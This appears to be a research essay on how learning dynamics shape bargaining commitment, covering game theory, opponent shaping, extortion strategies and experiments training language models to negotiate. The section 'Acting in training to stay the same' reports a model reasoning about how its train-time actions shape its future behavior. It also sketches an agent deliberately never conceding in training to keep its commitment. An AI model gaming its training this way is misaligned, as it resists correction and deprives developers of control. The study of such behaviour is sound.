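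However, the slower side does not always win. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the model as a game much like Chicken. If one side insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both yield, each gets *k*. Across all possible starting points, the slower population gets the better share more often when *k* is above 1 and less often when *k* is below 1.

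The Chicken table from the ten-dollar game shows why. Insisting on 8 dollars pays better than yielding as long as the other side insists less than 60 percent of the time. If both agents start above 60 percent, the slower learner ends up with the 8 dollars. For example, when both insist 80 percent of the time, insisting earns 1.60 dollars on average and yielding earns 2.60, so both learn to yield more. The faster learner drops below 60 percent first, and from then on the slower one does better by insisting. If both start below 60 percent, the faster learner gets the 8 dollars. At 50 percent, insisting earns 4 dollars on average and yielding earns 3.50, so both learn to insist more. The faster learner passes 60 percent first, and the slower one then does better by yielding.

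*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) reports that the effect reverses in an example with twenty players instead of two. Veller and colleagues also find that when *k* is large, a population under weaker selection does better at first but worse over a very long time, as rare mutations carry the two populations from one equilibrium to another. The short-run result is probably the relevant one for a training run of limited length.

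### What an agent learns from each kind of opponent

In the two runs above, a proposer and a responder learned together. Many developers instead train an agent against an opponent that doesn't learn, and the opponent's behavior then determines most of what the agent learns.

Against an opponent that always yields, *y* is 1 and the proposer's push towards low offers is 0.3*x*(1 − *x*), which is always positive. The agent learns to demand as much as it can, but it never meets a refusal, so it learns nothing about how to respond to one. If it later meets firm resistance, it will do whatever it did before this training or follow some habit that carries over from other tasks. This training therefore makes the agent greedy but not necessarily committed.

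An opponent that never yields instead trains the responder to accept low offers. If every offer is low, the push toward accepting is 0.2*y*(1 − *y*), and with a learning rate of 1 the responder goes from accepting half of the offers to accepting 99 percent in about 540 steps. This is the surest way to train an agent out of refusing, but the agent will then also give in to opponents who would have offered more if it had refused.

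Most practice partners fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the agent demands 0.8, the partner refuses, and the agent can either take 0.2 or repeat its demand one last time. If 30 percent of partners then give way, repeating the demand earns 0.24 on average, compared with 0.2 for accepting. An agent that cannot tell the partners apart learns to repeat its demand every time, even though 70 percent of these negotiations end with no deal. The agent is not committed by the definition used here, because holding out raises its expected reward. If there were another round after that, only firm partners would be left, so the agent would learn to hold out once and then accept.

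The 2026 paper *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tests something close to this last step, although not in bargaining. Language models played games in which a familiar tool usually worked, and they had to judge when to try something else. Although most of their successes involved the familiar tool, training made the models "decisive, not stubborn". They switched more where it raised their reward and less where it didn't, and on new problems they closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap between the original model's reward and the best possible. But when training seldom called for a switch, the models favored the familiar tool more and did worse than before training. Conceding after a refusal is the same kind of switch, so concessions probably have to succeed fairly often in training before an agent will make them when they are needed.

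In self-play, the agent has to do well against copies of itself. Suppose it can demand 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and starts by choosing each a third of the time. Against a copy, these demands earn 0.20, 0.33 and 0.27 on average. The agent shifts from 0.2 to 0.5, and as the low demand becomes rarer, the high one succeeds less often and declines too. The agent ends up demanding half. This convention between copies works even if neither can respond to anything.

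Self-play can also produce agents that often fail to agree. An agent that starts with many low demands may settle on demanding 0.2 a quarter of the time and 0.8 the rest. Both demands then earn 0.2 on average, a demand for half would earn only 0.125, and 56 percent of negotiations fail. In the Chicken game, the push towards insisting is *q*(1 − *q*)(3 − 5*q*) when the agent insists with probability *q*. This is zero at *q* = 0.6, so the agent ends up at the random equilibrium and fails to agree with its own copy 36 percent of the time.

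The agent can escape this if it knows which role it has, such as buyer or seller. A small initial difference between the roles then grows until the agent always insists in one and always yields in the other. A tester who saw it in only one role would call it stubborn or a pushover, depending on the role.

| Practice opponent | What the reward favors | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | The highest possible demand | How the agent reacts to a refusal |
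| Never yields | Accepting whatever is left | Whether others would have moved |
| Sometimes yields | Holding out while the odds are good | Rounds that few negotiations reach |
| A copy of itself | A demand that fits its own habits | Opponents with other habits |
| A varied population | A reply suited to each kind of opponent | Kinds of opponent the population lacks |

Selection continues after training, and it may reward different behavior. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers tend to give the next job to an AI agent that completed the last one, and that automated test environments often check only whether the agent finished the task. If finishing means reaching a deal, both practices favor an agent that accepts a share of 0.2 over one that holds out for half and sometimes gets no deal.

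### Why the gradient gives no credit for deterring an opponent

Schelling's house buyer gains from a commitment because the seller responds to it. One important way an opponent can respond is by learning, and an ordinary policy gradient does not account for this.

In the ultimatum game, if a responder accepted a fixed 65 percent of low offers, the proposer would learn to make only low offers, and the responder would earn 0.13 per negotiation. If the responder accepted a fixed 60 percent, the proposer would learn to make equal offers, and the responder would earn 0.5. The slightly more stubborn responder would eventually earn almost four times as much, but training still pushes a responder at 65 percent to accept more low offers.

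The two figures disagree because the gradient compares the responder's choices against the proposer as it is now. Written out in full, the effect of a small rise in *y* on the responder's payoff is

0.2*x* + (0.2*y* − 0.5) × (resulting change in *x*)

The first term is the extra 0.2 the responder gets from accepting low offers it would otherwise have refused. The second is its loss from receiving more low offers once the proposer has learned that it accepts them. Ordinary training includes only the first term. Opponent-shaping methods try to include the second, and they fall under the question of when an agent gains by not adapting.

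But an opponent can also respond within a single negotiation, and the gradient does account for that. Suppose the agent and its partner both demand 0.7, the money shrinks by 2 percent after each round, and the partner concedes after three refusals. An agent that accepts at once gets 0.3, while one that refuses three times gets about 0.66. The training program scores the whole negotiation by its final reward and makes every move in it more likely if that reward was better than average, so the early refusals get credit for the later concession. Flexible players in the reputation models also hold out to win a later concession.

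Training rewards an agent for appearing committed only up to the point where its partners give in. If all partners give in by the third refusal, an agent that would concede at the fifth earns the same as one that would never concede. Even if one partner in a hundred never gives in, the agent that never concedes loses only about 0.003 per negotiation. This kind of training can therefore produce either agent, and the developer could not tell which from the rewards.

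A trait that is not itself rewarded can still spread if it tends to occur with something that is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average level to how closely the trait is associated with success. In one simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If agents that refuse early demands also tend to be those that never give way, rewarding the early refusals could spread the second trait as well. But a trait that never shows in training can't become more or less common this way, and the slow responder's refusals no longer show once low offers have gone.

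### When self-play stops teaching anything

In the ultimatum game, the training pressure on the responder fades because proposers stop making low offers. The pressure can also vanish when every negotiation ends the same way, because it depends on how far a choice's reward differs from the average, and all the rewards are then equal.

*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained by self-play on three conversation games. In one, players trade five kinds of resources that each values differently, and in another they split two dollars under secret instructions. As training went on, the model played longer games and earned more reward, but its win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell. The results of its games against itself had become so predictable that nearly every reward matched the average, which shrank the gradient to almost nothing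 and left the model stuck with the habits it had at that point.

Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps two running averages of the reward, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. When the two match and the results vary little, the program treats learning as stalled. It then lowers the score of whichever result has become usual and raises the scores of rare ones. With this change, a model with four billion parameters won 32 percent of its resource negotiations against three stronger models, compared with 21 percent for the best of the other training methods, and 34 percent of its two-dollar games, compared with 28 percent.

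These games are weak evidence of how stubborn a model becomes when it is rewarded in dollars, because Wang and colleagues scored them as wins, draws and losses. The player with the larger payoff gets +1 and the other gets −1, and both get 0 if the payoffs are equal or time runs out. An even split of the two dollars therefore scores the same as no deal, and accepting 99 cents scores worse than walking away. A model that learns to maximize this score will refuse anything less than half. That is sensible under this scoring, but in dollars it is the behavior of a committed type that insists on an even split. Other studies of language models use different rewards.

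The scoring also affects the remedy. Two copies that always split the money evenly produce only draws, as do two copies that always fail to agree. Because the results are uniform in both cases, the program would disturb the good convention along with the bad one.

### Varied training

If a habit survives because training never tests it, more varied training should help, since it tests more habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several language models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments over strategies that fit only one.

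As a rough calculation, suppose an agent practices with ten kinds of partner, each with a different limit. A habit that works on only one kind, such as always asking the third kind for 0.6, is reinforced in a tenth of the negotiations. A general rule, such as finding out the partner's limit and asking for exactly that, is reinforced in all of them. The general rule can therefore start out ten times rarer than the habit and still receive as much reinforcement in total. With a hundred kinds of partner, it can start out a hundred times rarer. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, finds a similar trade-off, in which a general strategy that is rarer at the start needs more variety to win.

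Both works focus on a general strategy called reward-seeking, in which a model figures out what will score well and does that. A reward-seeking bargainer would be close to a responsive agent, because it would give way whenever it saw that doing so would score better. It would hold out just as readily if it saw more reward in that, and it might bluff.

The evidence that training produces such agents is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in an experiment that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking as training proceeds. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

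The agent's starting behavior also matters, because training only weakly reinforces choices that the agent rarely makes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the result "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Whatever the reward, a concession that the agent makes in one negotiation out of a thousand gets only about 1/250 of the reinforcement that it would get if the agent made it half the time. Varied partners cannot make up for this if the agent almost never tries conceding.

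## When an agent gains by not adapting

An ordinary policy gradient doesn't account for how an agent's behavior affects what its opponent learns. A developer can still capture some of the benefit of influencing the opponent by switching off the agent's learning. Suppose an agent insists on 8 dollars in every round of Chicken while its opponent keeps learning. The opponent earns nothing by insisting and 2 dollars by yielding. If it starts out insisting half the time and has a learning rate of 1, it yields 99 percent of the time after about 50 training steps.

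### What a fixed demand earns from a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general version of this result. A learner's *regret* is the amount by which it would have earned more had it played its single best action in every round. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Against any such learner, and under mild assumptions about the game, the other player can secure a total of at least

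(*V* − ε)*T* − o(*T*)

over *T* rounds. Here *V* is the leader's payoff, ε is any positive number, however small, and o(*T*) is an amount that becomes negligible compared with *T*. This takes no cleverness, because the player can simply use the leader's strategy every round, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out.

In Chicken, the learner loses 2 dollars each time it insists against an agent that always insists. If its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200 dollars, it can insist at most 100 times. The agent that always insists therefore earns at least 8 × 9,900 = 79,200 dollars, or 7.92 a round, compared with 3.20 in the random equilibrium.

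The ε is needed because the leader's preferred strategy may give the learner no reason to choose one reply over another. In the ten-dollar game, this happens when the agent demands all ten dollars, since its opponent gets nothing either way. If the agent demands 9.90, each refusal costs the learner only ten cents, so a learner with the same 200 dollars of regret could refuse 2,000 times, and the agent might average only 7.92 a round. If the agent demands 9, each refusal costs the learner a dollar, so the learner can refuse at most 200 times and the agent is guaranteed an average of at least 8.82.

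Unlike the reputation models, this argument doesn't require the opponent to believe that committed types exist. The learner may have no beliefs at all, and it gives way because yielding has earned it higher payoffs. The argument therefore holds even when the prior probability of committed types is exactly zero, which would rule out the reputational argument.

The guarantee is weaker when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the fixed player gets strictly less than the leader's payoff, because the learners also respond to each other.

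### When changing course pays more

In Chicken, no strategy earns more on average against a no-regret learner than insisting forever. Deng and colleagues prove that when a no-regret learner has only two actions, its opponent can't average more than the leader's payoff. But when the learner has three actions, the opponent can sometimes earn more by changing its strategy midway. The table shows their example, with one small payoff set to 0.1 for convenience. The row player's payoff comes first, and the column player is the learner.

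| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player's payoff as leader is 0. But suppose the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far, and the row player chooses Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, Left would have earned the learner 50, Middle −500 and Right 0. The learner has been playing Left, and the row player has earned nothing.

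Once the row player switches to Bottom, the total for Left falls by 1 a round and drops below the total for Right after 50 rounds. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total doesn't get back to zero until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds. The row player earns 2 in each of them, which averages about 0.9 a round over the whole game.

So the agent that gets the most out of this learner builds up a misleading history and then exploits it, rather than staying committed. A learner can protect itself by checking, for each of its actions, whether some other action would have done better in the rounds where it chose that one. Here, the check would show that it should have played Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can get more than the leader's payoff from a learner that passes this stricter test, known as *no swap regret*.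 But an opponent can still get the leader's payoff, so the test doesn't protect the learner against a plain fixed demand.

### Choosing whether to learn

If learners give way to fixed agents, developers must choose which kind to build. Suppose two developers can each release either an agent that always insists on 8 dollars or one that learns. Two learners usually settle into one of Chicken's unequal equilibria, and if each is equally likely to get the larger payoff, they average 5 dollars each. Ignoring the time that learning takes, the developers' payoffs are as follows:

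| | Other agent is fixed at 8 | Other agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is fixed at 8 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Own agent learns | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Developers choosing which agent to supply face the same game as in the Chicken table. Each wants to supply an agent that doesn't learn, but only if the other supplies one that does. If both choose at random, with the probabilities from Chicken's random equilibrium, 36 percent of the pairings never reach a deal.

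The choice has this structure only if a fixed agent gets more from a learner than another learner would, and a learner gets more from a fixed agent than another fixed agent would. The first condition can fail when the learner adapts slowly. If it holds out for more than three eighths of the rounds, the fixed agent averages less than 5 dollars. The second condition fails when the fixed agents' demands are modest. Two agents that always demand 5 dollars agree every time, so neither developer would gain by making its agent learn.

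Economists and computer scientists have begun to study such choices directly. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) defines a "meta-game" in which each player's action is a whole learning algorithm, and looks for pairs of algorithms from which neither player would gain by switching. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) measures the incentive to switch with a *rationality ratio*, which is the most an agent could earn by abandoning an algorithm, divided by what it earns by following it. In the table above, the ratio is 8/5, or 1.6.

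For two popular algorithms, fictitious play and regret matching, Bajaj and colleagues show that the ratio has no upper limit across games. They also construct two algorithms that, under mild assumptions, have a ratio of 1, which means that a player has nothing to gain by switching. One assumption is that players can see exactly what the others did. Without it, some games have no algorithm that keeps the ratio below any fixed limit. Private negotiations between AI agents may well not meet that assumption, since an agent often sees only the messages and the final terms.

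Developers can also choose how fast an agent learns. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms let learning algorithms set their prices, and the algorithms always end up at the competitive outcome. The firms earn profits along the way, so each picks the learning rate that maximizes its profit over the whole path. In bargaining, learning speed can also decide the final division, since the slower learner sometimes gets the larger share (the Red King effect).

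### Training an agent to anticipate learning

Instead of switching learning off, a developer can make an agent take account of its opponent's learning, which is called *opponent shaping*. The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts the opponent's next learning step and works out how its own behavior would change that step. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) writes out the update in terms of losses. In terms of expected reward *V*<sub>1</sub>, agent 1 changes its parameters θ<sub>1</sub> in the direction

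∇<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + (∇<sub>1</sub>Δθ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second term, Δθ<sub>2</sub> is the opponent's predicted learning step, ∇<sub>1</sub>Δθ<sub>2</sub> measures how agent 1's parameters affect that step, and ∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when the opponent's parameters change.

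The responder in the ultimatum game shows what the extra term does. Suppose the proposer makes low offers half the time (*x* = 0.5) and the responder accepts 65 percent of them (*y* = 0.65). The ordinary term is 0.2*x*, or 0.1, in favor of accepting more. If the responder expects the proposer to learn at rate α, the extra term is

α × 0.8*x*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> × (0.2*y* − 0.5) = −0.0185α

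When α is 1, the sum is still positive and the responder learns to accept more low offers, but when α is 10, the sum is −0.085 and the responder becomes more stubborn. Refusing has the same long-run value in both cases, but LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and a slow proposer barely changes in one step.

Chris Lu and colleagues designed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), published in 2022, to look further ahead. An inner agent plays the game, and an outer agent adjusts it over many rounds of the opponent's learning, aiming to maximize reward over the whole process. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

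In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and ordinary learners usually end up defecting. Two LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat. This policy is firm, but it refuses to cooperate only with a partner that defects, so opponent shaping doesn't always lead agents to demand the larger share.

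### When both agents expect the other to adjust

LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show what can go wrong when the opponent is another LOLA agent. They imagine two riders on a tandem who face opposite directions and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. Their losses, which each tries to make as small as possible, are

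(*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup> − 2*x* and (*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup> − 2*y*

Each rider would like to pedal forwards, but the squared term punishes both when their forces don't fit together. Ordinary learners come to rest where *x* + *y* = 1, and their losses average zero. A LOLA rider pushes harder, because it expects the other to ease off in response. When both do this, they come to rest at

*x* + *y* = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

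where α is the learning rate. Letcher and colleagues call this behavior "arrogant". In 300 training runs with a learning rate of 0.1, the losses averaged 4/9. Their formula shows how quickly the damage grows when each rider expects a faster response.

| Learning rate | Combined force *x* + *y* | Average loss per rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 |

Against an ordinary learner, the same assumption works very well. At a learning rate of 0.1, the riders' combined force settles at 1.125. After that, the ordinary learner reduces its force by 0.025 at every step, and the LOLA rider increases its own by the same amount. The LOLA rider's loss falls by 0.05 a step without limit, while the other's rises equally fast. In the long run, each rider therefore does better with LOLA whatever the other uses, although both would be better off if neither used it.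 The choice of method in this game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma rather than Chicken.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, weakens LOLA's extra term when it conflicts too strongly with a safer update, and also as learning nears a resting point. With this method, average losses in the tandem game returned to zero, and agents still learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The failure therefore comes from how LOLA applies its prediction, and need not affect every method of opponent shaping.

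### Language models that shape each other

LOLA was impractical for large models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the longer-horizon approach to language models, using two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt contained a running count of all outcomes so far.

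| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In their version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns about 3, and the one who swerves earns about 1. Without a shaper, one of the two learners finished ahead in each run, but neither did better overall across ten runs. When a shaper played against a learner, the shaper always won. Early in training, it began to swerve much less often and left the learner to adjust, much as a committed agent would. It still earned 2.95 against learners that initially swerved only a quarter of the time.

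In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's behavior was closer to the switching strategy of Deng and colleagues. It cooperated often at first, then less, held that level for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then gradually stopped. The learner earned 0.10 a round, although it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. It also lost nearly every round of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. A no-regret learner would not have kept doing this badly in either game. So theorems that limit how far anyone can exploit a no-regret learner may not protect a language model trained by standard methods.

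Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing the same risky option, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, both earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which chose between two fixed words and could not talk to its opponent.

Fixed parameters alone don't give an agent these advantages, because the policy they fix may be an accommodating one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with frozen parameters. The two divided coins after exchanging messages, and a private hand of rock, paper or scissors determined which of them valued the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes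 claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, went along with this.

Piche and colleagues got a different result with a frozen agent that they had trained by a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage*, *A*, is how much better it turned out than average. An ordinary policy gradient weights each action by the agent's own advantage, *A*<sub>1</sub>. Leaving out the discounting of past rounds, the new method weights it by

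*A*<sub>1</sub> + β × *A*<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the agent's own earlier advantages)

where *A*<sub>2</sub> is the opponent's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has been doing well, this reinforces actions that help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones, and a new learner trained against a frozen one learned to cooperate.

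Like committed agents, these agents leave others to adapt, but they insist on reciprocity rather than a large share. The method is not fully reliable, since two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents instead. It also failed when Piche and colleagues used the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family.

Adapting *within* a negotiation can also make an agent exploitable. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from earlier ones, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly chosen strategies. The models learned to identify their opponent's strategy during play and adjust to it. Weis and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort the frozen model by making it cooperate on unfair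 terms.

When Weis and colleagues trained two such extorters against each other, however, both became more cooperative. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also ended up cooperating. Those that trained only against another learner, or were told whom they faced, ended up defecting. The cooperation may arise partly because both players in this game gain by moving from mutual defection to cooperation. Two agents that each insist on 8 dollars out of 10 also gain if one of them gives way, but they still have to settle which one. The experiments did not include that kind of conflict.

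### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts that in 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered simple strategies, based only on the previous round, that force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extorter uses one of these strategies to keep its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple, χ, of its partner's gain. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that tit-for-tat is the case where χ is 1.

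With the payoffs given earlier, a player achieves a χ of 3 by cooperating with these probabilities:

- 80 percent after both cooperated
- 50 percent after it cooperated and its partner defected
- 30 percent after it defected and its partner cooperated
- 0 percent after both defected

If the partner always defects, it and the extorter each earn 1. If the partner always cooperates, it earns 1.8 and the extorter earns 3.4, so the partner gains 0.8 and the extorter gains three times as much, 2.4. A partner that adapts learns to cooperate because this raises its own payoff. In bargaining terms, the extorter has fixed its share of the surplus at 0.75.

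When two extorters meet, each demands three times the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they end up defecting forever and earn 1 each. An extorter also gets just 1 from a partner that refuses to cooperate on its terms. *Outlearning extortioners* calls such partners "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness and cooperation. Agents that insist on half similarly keep greedy ones out of a population.

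*Generous* strategies reverse the extorter's rule. With a factor of 3, a generous player accepts a shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff three times as large as its partner's. It always cooperates after both players cooperated, 70 percent of the time after it alone cooperated, 50 percent after it alone defected, and 20 percent after both defected. The table gives the row player's average payoff.

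| | Against an extorter | Against a generous player | Against one that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter | 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Generous player | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |

The extorter outscores a generous player 2.5 to 1.5 every time they meet. But in a large population of these two kinds, generous players earn 0.5 more than extorters whatever the mix, because a generous player scores more than an extorter would against either kind of opponent. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that extortion gives way to generosity in large evolving populations. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* likewise describes extortion as evolutionarily unstable.

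The number of agents trained together can therefore affect which strategy is selected. If one extorter trains with a single generous partner, the extorter scores higher, so a program that copies the better scorer will copy it. In a group of three, the extorter still leads, scoring 2.5 to each generous player's 2.25. They tie in a group of four, and the generous players lead in any larger group. A developer who trains two or three agents and keeps the best may thus select for extortion, while training five or more on the same game would select against it.

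The extorter would also benefit from scoring by rank, because it never earns less than its partner. A 2019 paper reports a similar result in its title, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

Generosity does not protect a population from extorters permanently either. Agents that always cooperate do as well as generous ones when there are no extorters, and slightly better when there are a few. They can therefore gradually replace the generous agents, and extorters can then spread until they make up a third of the population. The fair majority in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations declined for much the same reason.

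### Acting in training to stay the same

In every case so far, a developer or a selection process determines whether an agent adapts. An agent might also influence this itself if it understands that training will reinforce what it does.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report reasoning of this kind in a language model. They found it while reading transcripts of standard behavioral tests for Apollo Research, and had not tried to provoke it. The tests mentioned neither training nor future models. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

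The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could also preserve goals they don't want. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this behavior came from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about the training set-up during reinforcement learning. None of this concerned bargaining, and it is not evidence that GLM-5.3 or any other model protects a stubborn negotiating style.

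Policy-gradient training can reinforce a concession only if the agent sometimes makes it, so an agent may be able to protect a commitment by never conceding during training. A responder in the ultimatum game that deliberately refused every low offer in training would lose 0.2 each time, but it would never receive the reward that reinforces accepting.

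## What language models do when trained to negotiate

An ordinary policy gradient should teach an agent to hold out while its partners are likely to give way, and to concede once they are unlikely to. In 2026 several teams trained language models to negotiate for money or better terms, and their results give a first indication of whether this happens in practice.

Researchers trained negotiation programs before large language models existed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a haggling program, built by He He and colleagues (2018), in which one part chose each move and another put it into words. Chang (2020) trained neural networks through self-play to bargain over several issues at once.

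### Before training, models agree easily

Bergemann and colleagues held a tournament among five models that they had not trained to bargain: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. The seller was given the lowest price it could accept, and the buyer was given the highest price it could pay. The seller posted a price, then the two exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The table covers the 400 products on which both sides could gain.

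| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 percent of its remaining profit in each round, more than any other seller, and closed 95.6 percent of its deals. With a cost of 100 dollars, it would ask for 304 dollars, then 192, then 141. So o3 got the largest share by opening high and conceding quickly, which no committed type would do. As a buyer, it was closer to a hard bargainer, giving up 47 percent of its remaining surplus per round, the least of the five.

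Conceding more didn't lead to more deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67 percent per round and got both the smallest share and the lowest deal rate.

Some of the toughness came from the instructions, which advised every model to open aggressively, pace its concessions and walk away from bad deals. The concession rates also exclude failed negotiations, where a committed agent would be easiest to spot. But o3 failed to reach a deal in only 2 to 4 percent of its negotiations, so it can't often have held out until the talks failed.

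On the other 200 products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would have made at least one side worse off. GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 in 11.5 percent of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent, even though both had explicit instructions never to accept a loss.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They find that leading models routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance, and they attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness and agreement. They tested four OpenAI models. In one test, the models acted as buyers in a simulated marketplace and were scored on their share of the surplus. GPT-4.1 scored 0.80, GPT-5.1 scored 0.77 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.985. Since a failed negotiation scores zero, GPT-5.5 must have reached a deal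 in at least 98.5 percent of its negotiations while taking nearly all of the surplus. The finding that models give in easily therefore fits GPT-5.5 poorly, at least in this game.

The newest untrained models in these experiments are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) had each model sell contracts with seven to ten terms in 1,152 negotiations. Both reached a deal at least 99.9 percent of the time. They were told that any deal above their minimum was better than none, which encouraged them to agree.

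### A deadlock during training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over 802 products from Amazon. The buyer was a version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with 30 billion parameters. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. Each side could send up to six messages, and neither knew the other's limit. If they made a deal, the buyer's reward was

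(budget − price) / |budget − cost|

where cost is the seller's minimum. When a deal can benefit both sides, this is simply the buyer's share of the surplus. A failed negotiation earned 0, and a buyer that offered more than its budget got −1.

At each of 60 training steps, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. Training reinforced whatever the buyer did in the attempts that earned more than the average of the eight for that product. Liu and colleagues divide the results into four phases.

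| Training steps | Buyer's opening offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall steeply from close to the budget | The buyer keeps more of the surplus |
| 12–20 | Reach their first low point | Deadlock: long talks and the lowest deal rate of the run |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | Deals recover |
| 30–60 | Fall again | Longer talks, with a deal rate of about 90 percent |

On 128 products it had not seen in training, the trained buyer closed 92 percent of deals and kept 84 percent of the surplus from those deals. Before training, it closed 73 percent and kept 24 percent of the surplus. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, also closed 92 percent of its deals with the same seller, but kept only 44 percent of the surplus.

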